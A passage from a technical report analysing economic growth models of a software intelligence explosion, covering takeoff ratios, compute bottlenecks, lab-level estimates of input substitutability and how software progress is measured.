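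Anyone comparing these figures across papers should check what the letters mean. The "returns" in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* already include the deduction for fixed compute. Its median estimates are a λ of 0.6, a labour weight of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, which it multiplies and divides to get 1.2. That is a takeoff ratio. In the notation used here, r on its own would be 2.4, and multiplying 1.2 by the labour weight would deduct compute twice. (To make matters worse, the paper uses p for λ times the labour weight, and measures software in units of equivalent copies, so its η is 1 by definition.)

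### How much shorter each doubling gets

The takeoff ratio determines whether software progress speeds up, but not by how much. For that we need the exponent on A in the growth rate, which is

m = β × (takeoff ratio − 1)

Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^m, so the next doubling takes 2^(−m) times as long as the last. The sign of m depends only on whether the takeoff ratio is above 1, but its size also depends on β.

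The table uses takeoff ratios of 0.9 and 1.8, and two values of β. A β of 0.4 goes with a λ of 0.6, and a β of 0.2 with a λ of 0.3. Both pairs give an r of 1.5, so they fit Greenblatt's history equally well. The last column shows how long software takes to improve about a thousandfold (ten doublings) if it starts by growing 3.5-fold a year.

| Takeoff ratio | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
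| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 3% longer | 6.4 years |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1% longer | 5.9 years |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 10% shorter | 3.3 years |
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 20% shorter | 2.2 years |

Constant exponential growth would take 5.5 years, so growth fizzles very slowly at a takeoff ratio of 0.9. With a β of 0.4, the growth rate would take 25 doublings, or about 20 years, to halve. The threshold at 1 is mathematically sharp, but worlds slightly below and slightly above it would look nearly the same for years.

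In the table, the higher β goes with the faster explosion, even though a higher β means that improvements get harder faster. This happens because the table holds the takeoff ratio fixed, so a higher β requires a higher λ. Software growth then responds more strongly to both extra research and extra difficulty, and the larger effect outweighs the other by more.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with much larger exponents. It averages central estimates for three subfields of AI from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and gets a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The example leaves out compute, so the takeoff ratio is λ/β, about 1.39, and m is 0.39. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of software progress increases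 tenfold in about 17 months.

A takeoff ratio of 1.39 shortens each doubling by 24% in this example, while the ratio of 1.8 in the table shortens it by 20% at most. Most of the speed in this example comes from the size of the exponents. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the research effort more than doubles the rate of progress, which is the opposite of stepping on toes. If λ were 0.6 and the ratio stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.43 and each doubling would take 89% as long as the last. The tenfold increase in pace would then take about three years, which is still very fast but twice as long as in the example, with the same evidence about r.

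The median estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* give an m of only 0.05, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. The paper still gets rapid progress because it assumes that automating research immediately multiplies the pace of software progress, by a factor of 8 in the median case. Such a boost divides every later doubling time by the same number, so it doesn't affect whether the doublings get shorter or longer.

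#### Checking a claim about infinity

These formulas let us check a claim in a footnote to deep's comment. deep asked Claude how steep the curve would be at a takeoff ratio of 1.056, which was their figure for 4-fold yearly software growth before Greenblatt noticed an arithmetic slip (the corrected figure is 0.99). Claude's answers varied between attempts, but in all of them software grew about fivefold in the first year and reached infinity by the end of the second.

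There is a simple formula for the time to infinity. Write g for the growth rate. It rises by m per cent for each 1% improvement in software, and software improves at rate g, so g increases at a rate of m × g². This means that 1/g falls by exactly m every year, and it reaches zero, where growth is infinite, after

1 / (m × starting growth rate) years

With a β of 0.4, m is 0.4 × 0.056, or 0.0224. Growth of 4-fold a year corresponds to a starting rate of 1.39, so the time to infinity is about 32 years, not two. Software would grow 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.3-fold in the second, and after ten years it would be growing about 7.5-fold a year.

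Changing β does not fix the footnote. Reaching infinity in two years would require a β of about 6.4 and a λ of about 11, which means that doubling research input would make progress about 2,000 times faster. If λ is at most 1, β is at most 0.57 and reaching infinity takes at least 23 years. A 16-fold boost at the start would also shorten the time to two years, but software would then grow far more than fivefold in the first year.

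The formula assumes that nothing changes along the way, so even the 32-year figure is not a forecast. At this takeoff ratio, the growth rate doubles only after about 45 doublings of software, an improvement of more than 13 orders of magnitude. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* guesses that training efficiency has between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude left to gain once AI can do all the research, so software could easily reach its limits before anyone noticed the acceleration.

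#### Time that software can't remove

In the law of motion, software becomes infinite in finite time whenever the takeoff ratio stays above 1. Milder acceleration isn't possible, because the growth rate rises as a positive power of A, and any positive power is enough to produce infinity in finite time. Tadepalli notes that the conditions for sustained acceleration and for infinity in finite time are identical in his own model too. This result depends on using power laws. If the growth rate rose with the logarithm of A instead, software would accelerate without ever becoming infinite.

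The law also assumes that each improvement raises research input immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time each round of the feedback loop takes the "generation time". He finds that software can't grow to infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, ten years contain at most 120 rounds, and 120 finite improvements don't add up to an infinite one. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that people or machines must solve some research problems one after another and that hardware can run only so fast.

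Training new models is one source of such delays. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes a variant in which training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up. Developers use some of their software gains to shorten the runs, at a rate of one extra doubling of software each time the pace of progress doubles. In this report's notation, a positive m becomes m/(1 + m). An m of 0.32 falls to 0.24, so each doubling is 15% shorter than the last instead of 20%. The adjustment never changes the sign of m, so it slows the acceleration but doesn't affect whether the takeoff ratio passes the test.

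## When does the size of the increase matter after all?

The takeoff ratio gives the same result for every multiplier because λ, β, p and η are constants in the law of motion. If any of them changes as software improves, a doubling can pass the test while a tenfold increase fails it, and in this case the difference is real. They could change if chips become scarce relative to researchers, or if software reaches the limit of how far it can improve.

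### Too many researchers for the chips

In the Cobb–Douglas function used so far, doubling labour has the same effect no matter how many automated researchers a laboratory already has. That is hard to believe if a billion of them share the same chips, since most would be waiting to run an experiment.

Economists allow for this with a function in which the elasticity of substitution (σ) can take values other than 1. σ measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for missing chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one becomes a bottleneck. At exactly 1 the function is Cobb–Douglas. Setting σ to 0.5 and keeping Greenblatt's weights gives

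E = 1 / (0.4/C + 0.6/L)

Suppose compute stays at 1 and labour starts at 1, so research input also starts at 1. Doubling labour raises research input to 1.43, and a tenfold increase raises it to 2.17. As labour grows, 0.6/L shrinks towards zero, so no amount of labour can raise research input above 1/0.4, or 2.5.

The elasticity of research input with respect to labour is now 0.6/(0.4L + 0.6). It starts at 0.6, as before, but falls as labour grows. The takeoff ratio at each point is this elasticity multiplied by r = 1.5 and by η = 2, which means that labour grows as the square of software. The last column assumes λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4.

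| Labour | Software | Research input | Takeoff ratio | Growth rate relative to the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 1× | 1× | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 2× | 1.41× | 1.43× | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 3× | 1.73× | 1.67× | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 10× | 3.16× | 2.17× | 0.39 | 1.01 |
| 100× | 10× | 2.46× | 0.04 | 0.68 |

Progress speeds up until labour has tripled, then slows down. The growth rate peaks only 9% above its starting value. If software initially improves 3.5-fold a year, the acceleration ends after about five months.

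A doubling of software leaves growth 8% faster than at the start, while a tenfold improvement leaves it 32% slower. These results are consistent with each other, unlike those from Greenblatt's original formula, which also varied with the size of the improvement. Quadrupling software in one step multiplies the growth rate by 0.94, and doubling it twice multiplies the rate by 1.08 and then by 0.87, which also comes to 0.94. The second factor is lower because the second doubling starts with four times as many researchers per chip.

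More generally, as long as β is constant, an n-fold improvement in software leaves growth faster than before if the takeoff ratio averages above 1 over all the doublings along the way.

How soon the bottleneck arrives depends heavily on σ. The next table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| σ | Highest possible research input | Labour when acceleration ends | Software when acceleration ends |
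| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.5× | 3× | 1.7× |
| 0.7 | 8.5× | 13× | 3.6× |
| 0.8 | 39× | 81× | 9× |
| 0.9 | about 3,800× | about 20,000× | 140× |
| 1 | no limit | never | never |

Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argues that a similar value would make a software-only singularity fizzle out before software had improved tenfold. The example is consistent with this, since acceleration ends at a 3.6-fold improvement.

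Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against using estimates of σ from other industries. Economists typically estimate it from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would change the ratio by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Firms take years to do this, but fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks. The estimates also reflect only increases in the number of workers, whereas an explosion would bring smarter workers too.

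Forethought relies more on an argument about maximum speeds. If compute and labour have equal weights and labour becomes unlimited, software progress can become at most 2 times faster when σ is 0.5, about 6 times faster when it is 0.7, and 32 times faster when it is 0.83. Forethought considers a maximum below 10 implausible and doubts that even 30 is high enough, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. It therefore puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This range depends on judgement about a situation nobody has been in, but so would applying an estimate from factory data.

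Forethought concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. That seems right about the pace of progress but not about its acceleration. With a σ of 0.83 and equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour still makes progress about 10 times faster, compared with 32 times under Cobb–Douglas. But the elasticity of progress with respect to labour falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the takeoff ratio starts at 1.2, the median estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, it drops below 1 once labour has grown only 5.4-fold. Progress would then be faster than today's but already slowing down.

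### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. The conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* describe the long run, when AI labour has become enormous and η is 1.

If σ is below 1, research input approaches a ceiling, so the growth rate can keep rising only if β is negative, meaning improvements get easier to find in percentage terms. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

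If σ is above 1, the condition is r > 1. The compute weight drops out because labour eventually accounts for nearly all of the research input. A test can therefore fail for small increases and pass for large ones. For example, if σ is 2, r is 1.5 and η is 1, the takeoff ratio starts at 0.9, so progress slows at first. The ratio rises as labour's share grows, and reaches 1 when software is 1.8 times better. Growth is still slower than at the start when software has doubled, but it is faster after a tenfold improvement.

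Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories respond to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory minimizing its costs buys more compute per researcher. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads to 2% more compute per researcher. If σ is zero, the laboratory keeps the same mix.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each laboratory was probably using. Some wages came from financial statements, and the rest from sources such as job postings. The laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report that gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

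Two versions of the analysis give very different estimates of σ. When the input to research is compute, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When the input is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the scale of its largest models, σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, so the second estimate is best read as near zero. Extra researchers would then achieve nothing without extra experiments.

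The disagreement comes from what counts as the price of the second input. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when they can easily substitute it for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their scale became more expensive relative to wages. If the price of such an experiment is the one that counts, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was becoming more expensive, which buyers do when they can't replace it.

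Neither result is convincing. Whitfill and Wu consider the data for the compute version better, but they point out that if this version were right, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate. Adding that control changes the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. The experiments version has a worse problem with its data. Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcounts moved with prices once training compute is held fixed.

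The estimate of 2.58 is also less certain than its standard error suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. That is below 1, where a different condition for an explosion applies, although the paper describes the estimates in that check as "qualitatively similar".

Other economists leave open whether experimental compute is a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues list it as a possible one if it strongly complements the capabilities of models, and Tadepalli leaves the question to future research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they get done, which would be the most direct way to find out.

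### Cheaper experiments

The ceiling on research input depends on the assumption that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Forethought disputes this, because an algorithm that needs half the computation lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Better software would then increase both inputs to research.

To see how much this helps, suppose that the number of experiments on fixed chips grows as A^κ. If κ is 0, better software doesn't make experiments any cheaper, and if κ is 1, doubling the software level doubles the number of experiments. Labour grows as A^η, as before. When σ is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually determines how fast research input can grow, so the condition for lasting acceleration becomes

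r × (the smaller of κ and η) > 1

The condition can't hold when κ is 0, which is Whitfill and Wu's result for a positive β. When κ is 1 and η is 2, the condition reduces to r > 1. Greenblatt's inputs give an r of 1.5, so in that case running experiments with less compute seems to remove the bottleneck entirely.

But that r no longer applies, because Greenblatt's research input included only people and chips. If better software lets each experiment use less compute, it was already doing so in the years he drew on. With a κ of 1, the number of experiments grew 14-fold a year, 4-fold from extra compute times 3.5-fold from better software. With the weights still at 0.4 and 0.6, research input grew 3.8-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, so r falls from 1.5 to 0.94 and the condition for lasting acceleration narrowly fails.

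The same correction applies under Cobb–Douglas, where it has a curious effect. The takeoff ratio becomes

(growth of A × [(1 − p)η + pκ]) / (p × growth of C + (1 − p) × growth of L + pκ × growth of A)

Reducing the compute needed per experiment adds the same amount, pκ times the growth of A, to the ratio's numerator and denominator, which always moves the ratio towards 1 but never past it. On Greenblatt's inputs, with η = 2 and κ = 1, the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.5. The record of past progress already includes any help researchers got from this reduction, so a forecaster who adds it separately counts it twice.

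When σ is below 1, experiments that need less compute delay the bottleneck. With a σ of 0.5 and the corrected r, acceleration lasts until software is 1.7 times better if κ is 0, 2.8 times better if κ is 0.5, and about 21 times better if κ is 1. Raising κ from 0 to 1 therefore makes a negligible acceleration substantial, but not permanent with these inputs.

The size of κ depends on which experiments matter. Whitfill and Wu's frontier version implies that κ is 0. Better algorithms make a laboratory's experiments more efficient, but they improve its largest models by the same proportion, so the number of experiments near the frontier doesn't change.

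Forethought replies that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a strong objection to a σ of zero, because research input would then not have grown at all. With a β of 0.4, a 43-fold improvement in software (three years' worth on Greenblatt's figures) would then have cut the growth rate by nearly 80%. The objection is weaker against a σ of, say, 0.7, since the growing number of researchers could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

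Laboratories might also learn what they need from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. But Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for this, and a constant factor changes neither the conditions for an explosion nor the estimate of σ. A laboratory that can always work at a thousandth of full scale can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that number still doesn't grow. To relieve the bottleneck, experiments would have to keep getting smaller relative to the largest models.

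Greenblatt thinks the compute needed for experiments that run an existing model, or train it for a fixed number of steps, will fall in proportion to the compute needed to run AI researchers. He expects a smaller reduction for experiments that train a model from scratch. This suggests that κ is close to 1 for some kinds of research and lower for others. Researchers would presumably move towards the kinds that need less compute, such as improving prompts and tools, although nobody knows how much progress that work could produce.

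### Running out of improvements

Even a laboratory with unlimited chips for its experiments can't improve software forever. Eth and Davidson point out that r must be zero once software is as good as physics allows on given hardware, because more research can't improve it further. They see no reason to expect this limit to be just above human ability, since humans are presumably only the first animals clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible.

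Some of the fall in r could happen as soon as the stock of chips stops growing. In the past, each new scale of hardware may have brought its own easy improvements, which researchers on fixed hardware wouldn't get. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* allows for this by multiplying its estimate of the returns by 9/16. The factor comes from image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months when researchers measured it at a fixed level of performance, and every 9 months on a measure that didn't fix the level.

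For the rest of the decline, the paper assumes the takeoff ratio falls by a constant amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If the ratio is 1.7 and the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, it falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would therefore bring the ratio to about 1.2, which is how the paper arrives at its median.

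This is a strong assumption. Under it, acceleration ends after software has covered a fraction of the distance to the limit equal to

1 − 1/(starting takeoff ratio)

measured in orders of magnitude. For a starting ratio of 1.2, that is one sixth of the way. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress starts to slow down after software has improved about 70-fold, with more than nine orders of magnitude still to go.

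Greenblatt thinks returns probably hold up for longer and then fall sharply near the limit. He based this partly on the history of semiconductors and said he wasn't very confident. Davidson replied that the comparison is hard because nobody knows how close chips are to their own limit. But he guessed that Greenblatt would be right if the limit for chips is Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

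The two assumptions lead to very different peaks in the pace of software progress, which the table gives relative to the pace just after AI takes over the research. The figures are for a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, a λ of 0.6 and a labour weight of 0.5. In the late-fall case, the ratio stays constant for the first ten orders of magnitude.

| Starting takeoff ratio | Peak pace, steady fall | Peak pace, late fall |
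| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.1× | 3.2× |
| 2.4 | 5.3× | 56× |

If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily, the feedback loop adds only about 12% to the pace. The assumption about how r declines matters more here than whether r starts at 1.2 or 1.0.

The paper acknowledges that its assumption about how returns change could be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay roughly the same until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, or they might collapse early because most of the remaining improvements need experiments too large for the available chips. In the second case, the compute bottleneck and the decline in r would be the same effect, and a forecaster who deducted both in full would be counting it twice.

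#### Simulating the whole path

The takeoff ratio changes during an explosion, so a single calculation can't give the explosion's size. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore simulates it one doubling of software at a time, with compute held fixed. The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster. It calculates how long the next doubling takes, lowers the takeoff ratio by the constant amount, and repeats.

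Each run draws four numbers at random. The initial boost to the pace of software progress is between 2-fold and 32-fold, and the starting takeoff ratio is between 0.4 and 3.6. The elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to labour (λ times the labour weight) is between 0.15 and 0.6. The distance to the limit is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude.

That last range is the least certain. It starts with a guess that the first fully automated researchers will need 10^28 calculations to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24. Allowing for error, matching human learning would improve efficiency by 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. The other 4 to 10 come from ways a machine could learn more efficiently than a person. For example, the human brain sees very little data for its size, and even experts spend only a small part of their lives studying their subject.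 The paper acknowledges that gains this large would far exceed any on record. The largest it mentions is a hundredfold reduction over three years in the compute needed to train a model like GPT-2.

The results are in years of AI progress at the recent overall rate. Better software and more compute are assumed to have contributed equally to that rate, so three years of progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement.

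| Progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

About 42% of the runs start with a takeoff ratio below 1, so their progress slows from the first doubling. Some can still fit several years of progress into one year, because a large initial boost takes time to wear off. The chance of fitting ten years into one depends much more on the ratio staying above 1 over many orders of magnitude.

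In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. This variant also starts earlier, with higher returns and more room for improvement, so gradual automation alone doesn't explain the increase. The authors call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise against taking more than one significant figure seriously. The probabilities follow from inputs that are mostly guesses.

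### Accelerating now or accelerating forever

When elasticities change, a forecaster must choose where to measure them. A **local test** uses their current values to determine whether the next small improvement will speed up progress. A **limiting test** uses the values they approach as software becomes extremely good, and determines whether acceleration can last forever. Both are scale-invariant because neither involves a multiplier. When elasticities are constant, the two tests are the same, so the earlier derivations could ignore the difference.

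Whitfill and Wu's conditions apply in the limit. With an r of 1.5, an η of 2 and a σ of 0.9, software fails them because research input eventually hits a ceiling. But it passes the local test at 1.8 and keeps accelerating until it is 140 times better. Anyone worried about the consequences would call that an explosion, and it meets the definition of self-sustaining acceleration while it lasts.

Physical limits make the limiting test even less useful for forecasting. If r eventually falls to zero, software fails the test whether it has one order of magnitude left to gain or sixteen. The test is still useful for checking models, since any model that passes it predicts infinite software and must be leaving something out.

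Passing the local test isn't enough for a forecast either. With a σ of 0.5, software also starts with a takeoff ratio of 1.8, but its growth rate never rises more than 9%. The local test can't distinguish this case from one with a σ of 0.9, because the two functions have the same slope at the starting point.

Most forecasters care about something in between, such as whether software can improve by roughly Greenblatt's threshold of 500-fold before progress slows down. In the example with a fixed number of experiments, progress keeps accelerating through a 500-fold improvement only if σ is at least 0.92. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10, which is too large to distinguish 0.92 from 0.8. At 0.8, acceleration ends after a ninefold improvement.

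## Does the answer depend on how software is measured?

With Greenblatt's inputs, the takeoff ratio is 0.9 if the conversion exponent (η) from software to research labour is 1, and 1.8 if η is 2. The right value of η depends on what the software level (A) stands for.

### Running a model, training a model, and what the model can do

The most direct measure of software is the compute needed to run a model of a given ability. η is 1 on this measure, as long as labour is defined as the number of copies.

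Chan and colleagues count this way to estimate the size of an AI workforce. They put OpenAI's capacity at around 10^13 tokens a day, a token being the fragment of text a language model handles at one step. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. If expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 gives about 20 million researchers, with a tenfold uncertainty in both directions.

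The answer depends on which ability the forecaster picks. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of running a language model fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the capability milestone. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware, but the range is too wide to describe with a single rate.

This measure also leaves out tasks that no earlier model could do at any price. deep, who repaired Greenblatt's test, complained that people conflate doing known tasks more cheaply with doing new ones, but conceded that the boundary between the two is blurred. Suppose a model completes a task once in 10,000 attempts. If someone can recognise the success, a later model that succeeds every time represents just a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. But if the task has ten steps, each with those odds, and nobody can check them separately, the earlier model's chance of success is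 1 in 10^40, so in practice the later model has a new ability.

Most estimates of software progress, including Greenblatt's, use the compute needed to *train* a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of this quantity. In their example, the training compute needed to match GPT-2's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

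Training efficiency also matters for misuse. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that estimates of efficiency gains in pre-training, the initial training on a large body of data, run to several-fold a year. It raises the possibility that soon after frontier models can help novices develop bioweapons, novices might have enough compute to train such models themselves.

A count of arithmetic operations misses some software gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of fitting a model to particular hardware, such as by splitting a training run efficiently across many chips, which cuts costs without reducing the number of operations. Gains of this kind are limited, because if code already uses half of what a chip can deliver, better code can at most double its speed.

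The remaining option is to measure capability itself. Cunningham and colleagues mention two common metrics and say that both have flaws. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Both are closer to what a forecaster wants to know about an AI researcher, but neither is expressed as a number of researchers.

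### Two cases, one condition

Chan and colleagues find it "frustratingly" unclear how A should weigh efficiency against capability. They set the problem aside by modelling two pure cases.

In one case, every software improvement reduces the compute needed to run AI, and A measures how efficiently AI runs. The number of automated researchers is proportional to A, so research input is too.

In the other, every improvement reduces the compute needed to train AI, and the developer uses the saved compute to train a more capable model. The chips then support better researchers, not more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, and call this assumption "potentially questionable".

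In both cases, research input is a constant times A, so the condition is r > 1. But forecasters face a different problem in each case when they try to apply it.

When A measures running efficiency, η is known but r isn't. Existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how similar the returns are under the two measures. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* offers a rough conversion based on the Chinchilla paper, which studied how best to divide training compute between a larger model and more data. Under this conversion, a 4-fold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model by a factor of 2 to 4. The lower figure follows from the rule that the best model size grows as the square root of training compute, so a quarter of the compute means a model half as large, which takes half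 as much compute to run. Running efficiency then doubles at least half as often as training efficiency, and at most equally often. The example in Chan and colleagues has an r of 1.39, so r for running efficiency would lie between 0.69 and 1.39, a range that includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

When A measures training efficiency, r is estimated from the right kind of data, but η is a guess. With an r of 1.39 and no compute bottleneck, progress accelerates if η is above 0.72. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect η to be above 1, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

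### How much labour does a doubling buy?

Greenblatt originally put η at 1.0 to 1.1, meaning that each doubling of training efficiency brings 1.0 to 1.1 doublings of labour. He reasoned that software can make AI researchers cheaper, faster or better, and combined the three as

labour = (cost reduction)^0.7 × (speed increase)^0.3 × (gain in quality)

Labour is measured here as the same staff working faster. The exponent of 0.7 is his usual penalty for adding people who work in parallel. Faster thinking avoids that penalty, so the formula adds the missing 0.3 back to the exponent for any part of the gain that comes as speed.

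He guessed that doubling training efficiency is about as hard as cutting running costs 2.38-fold, or 2^1.25, because making an existing ability cheaper is usually somewhat easier than stretching frontier compute further. Speed is harder to improve, since a model has to compute its layers one after another. If a model shrinks in depth and width together, its size varies as the cube of the number of layers, so an 8-fold cut in size only halves the layers and doubles the speed. Speed therefore rises as the cube root of the cost reduction. Leaving quality out for the moment, the exponent is

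1.25 × 0.7 + 1.25 × (1/3) × 0.3 = 0.875 + 0.125 = 1.0

Greenblatt called the round number a coincidence. He raised it to about 1.1 because developers could also put effort directly into speed and quality where that was more effective. Given his other inputs, the break-even value of η is 1.11.

He was also "pretty confused" about the 1.25 and thought anything from 0.5 to 2 was plausible. That range gives an η between 0.4 and 1.6 and a takeoff ratio between 0.36 and 1.44.

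Davidson thought that the biggest omission was quality. When training efficiency doubles, a developer can use the same chips to train a model with twice the effective compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* breaks the benefit into two parts:

- The model is more capable, so each unit of computation spent on running it yields more output. This is worth some number of doublings, N.
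- The model is smaller than a model of that ability would have been under the old methods, by a factor of √2. This is worth half a doubling.

The total is N + 0.5 doublings, where N is the number from capability alone. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest a total of about 1.7, which makes N about 1.2, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, which makes N about 2.0. Davidson gave the experiments more weight and settled on a total of 2.

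This is thin evidence for such an important number. Neither source has data on AI systems doing AI research at different levels of training efficiency. A developer could test the number fairly directly by giving two generations of model the same research tasks and the same inference budget, then comparing how much each got done.

Greenblatt accepted the point about capability and moved to an η of about 2, but he seems to have mixed two units in doing so. Davidson's comment refers to two doublings of *parallel* labour, whereas Greenblatt measures labour as the same staff working faster. In the median case of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, 30 times as many researchers speed up progress 2.8-fold, while researchers who think 30 times faster speed it up 5.5-fold. With Greenblatt's penalty of 0.7, two doublings of parallel labour equal 1.4 doublings in his unit.

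| Assumption about labour | η | Takeoff ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper and faster copies only | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Some effort redirected to speed and quality | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| Davidson's two doublings, converted to Greenblatt's unit | 1.4 | 1.26 |
| Davidson's two doublings, taken over unconverted | 2.0 | 1.80 |

The converted figure still passes, but with much less to spare than 1.8. (Doing the whole calculation in parallel workers gives the same result to within rounding, because the labour weight then falls from 0.6 to 0.42.)

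Another commenter gave a further argument for a high η. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, seems to differ by perhaps a factor of ten between the very best researchers and those at the 90th percentile, although their brains are nearly the same size and have had similar amounts of experience. If such small differences in brain size and experience matter this much, better AI might gain a lot from taste alone. Greenblatt thought this could raise his original exponent from 1.0 to something like 1.3.

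*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* reports a different estimate by Greenblatt, who suggested that a million-fold increase in effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times faster and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed multiply labour by 1,000^0.7 × 4, or about 500, which corresponds to an η of only 0.45. Any higher η has to come from the copies being more capable.

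The paper puts the resulting gap between an AI researcher and a top human expert at about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. If a top expert gets 10 times as much done as a median one, and the gaps multiply, three gaps are worth a factor of 1,000 and η is 0.95. For η to reach 1.4, a top expert would have to get about 80 times as much done as a median one. That would be absurd for most jobs, but it is less absurd for research, where a median expert might never have the crucial idea. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the value of talent.

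#### Leaving capability out

An appendix to the same paper ignores capability and counts only reductions in running costs. It lowers the starting estimate of the returns from 1.4 to about 1, because training gains don't fully carry over to running costs. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to include techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and storing a model's numbers with less precision. The paper therefore considers it fairly likely that progress would accelerate even without gains in capability.

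That conclusion looks too optimistic. The appendix omits two deductions that the paper's main estimate includes, one for scarcer experimental compute and one for a fixed scale of hardware. Applying them in the same proportions would lower the range to about 0.4 to 0.8. Greenblatt's inputs also give a takeoff ratio of at most 0.9 when η is between 0.5 and 1. Both sets of numbers yield an explosion only if capability gains count as labour.

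### Changing the label on the same history

Since the level of technology has no natural units, as Tadepalli pointed out, a forecaster can measure software by A² instead of A without changing the forecast. Write B for A². B grows at twice the percentage rate of A, and A^(−β) is the same thing as B^(−β/2), so

growth rate of B = 2θ × E^λ × B^(−β/2)

When software is measured as B = A² instead of A, the parallel-effort exponent (λ) stays the same and the difficulty exponent (β) halves, so r doubles. Labour that grew as A² now grows as B, so η halves. The changes in r and η cancel, leaving the takeoff ratio the same.

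The table shows the same history under three labels, using Greenblatt's inputs with a λ of 0.6. It uses his unconverted η of 2 to match the earlier ratio of 1.8.

| Software measured as | Yearly growth | β | r | η | Takeoff ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √A | 1.87× | 0.8 | 0.75 | 4 | 1.8 |
| A | 3.5× | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| A² | 12.25× | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |

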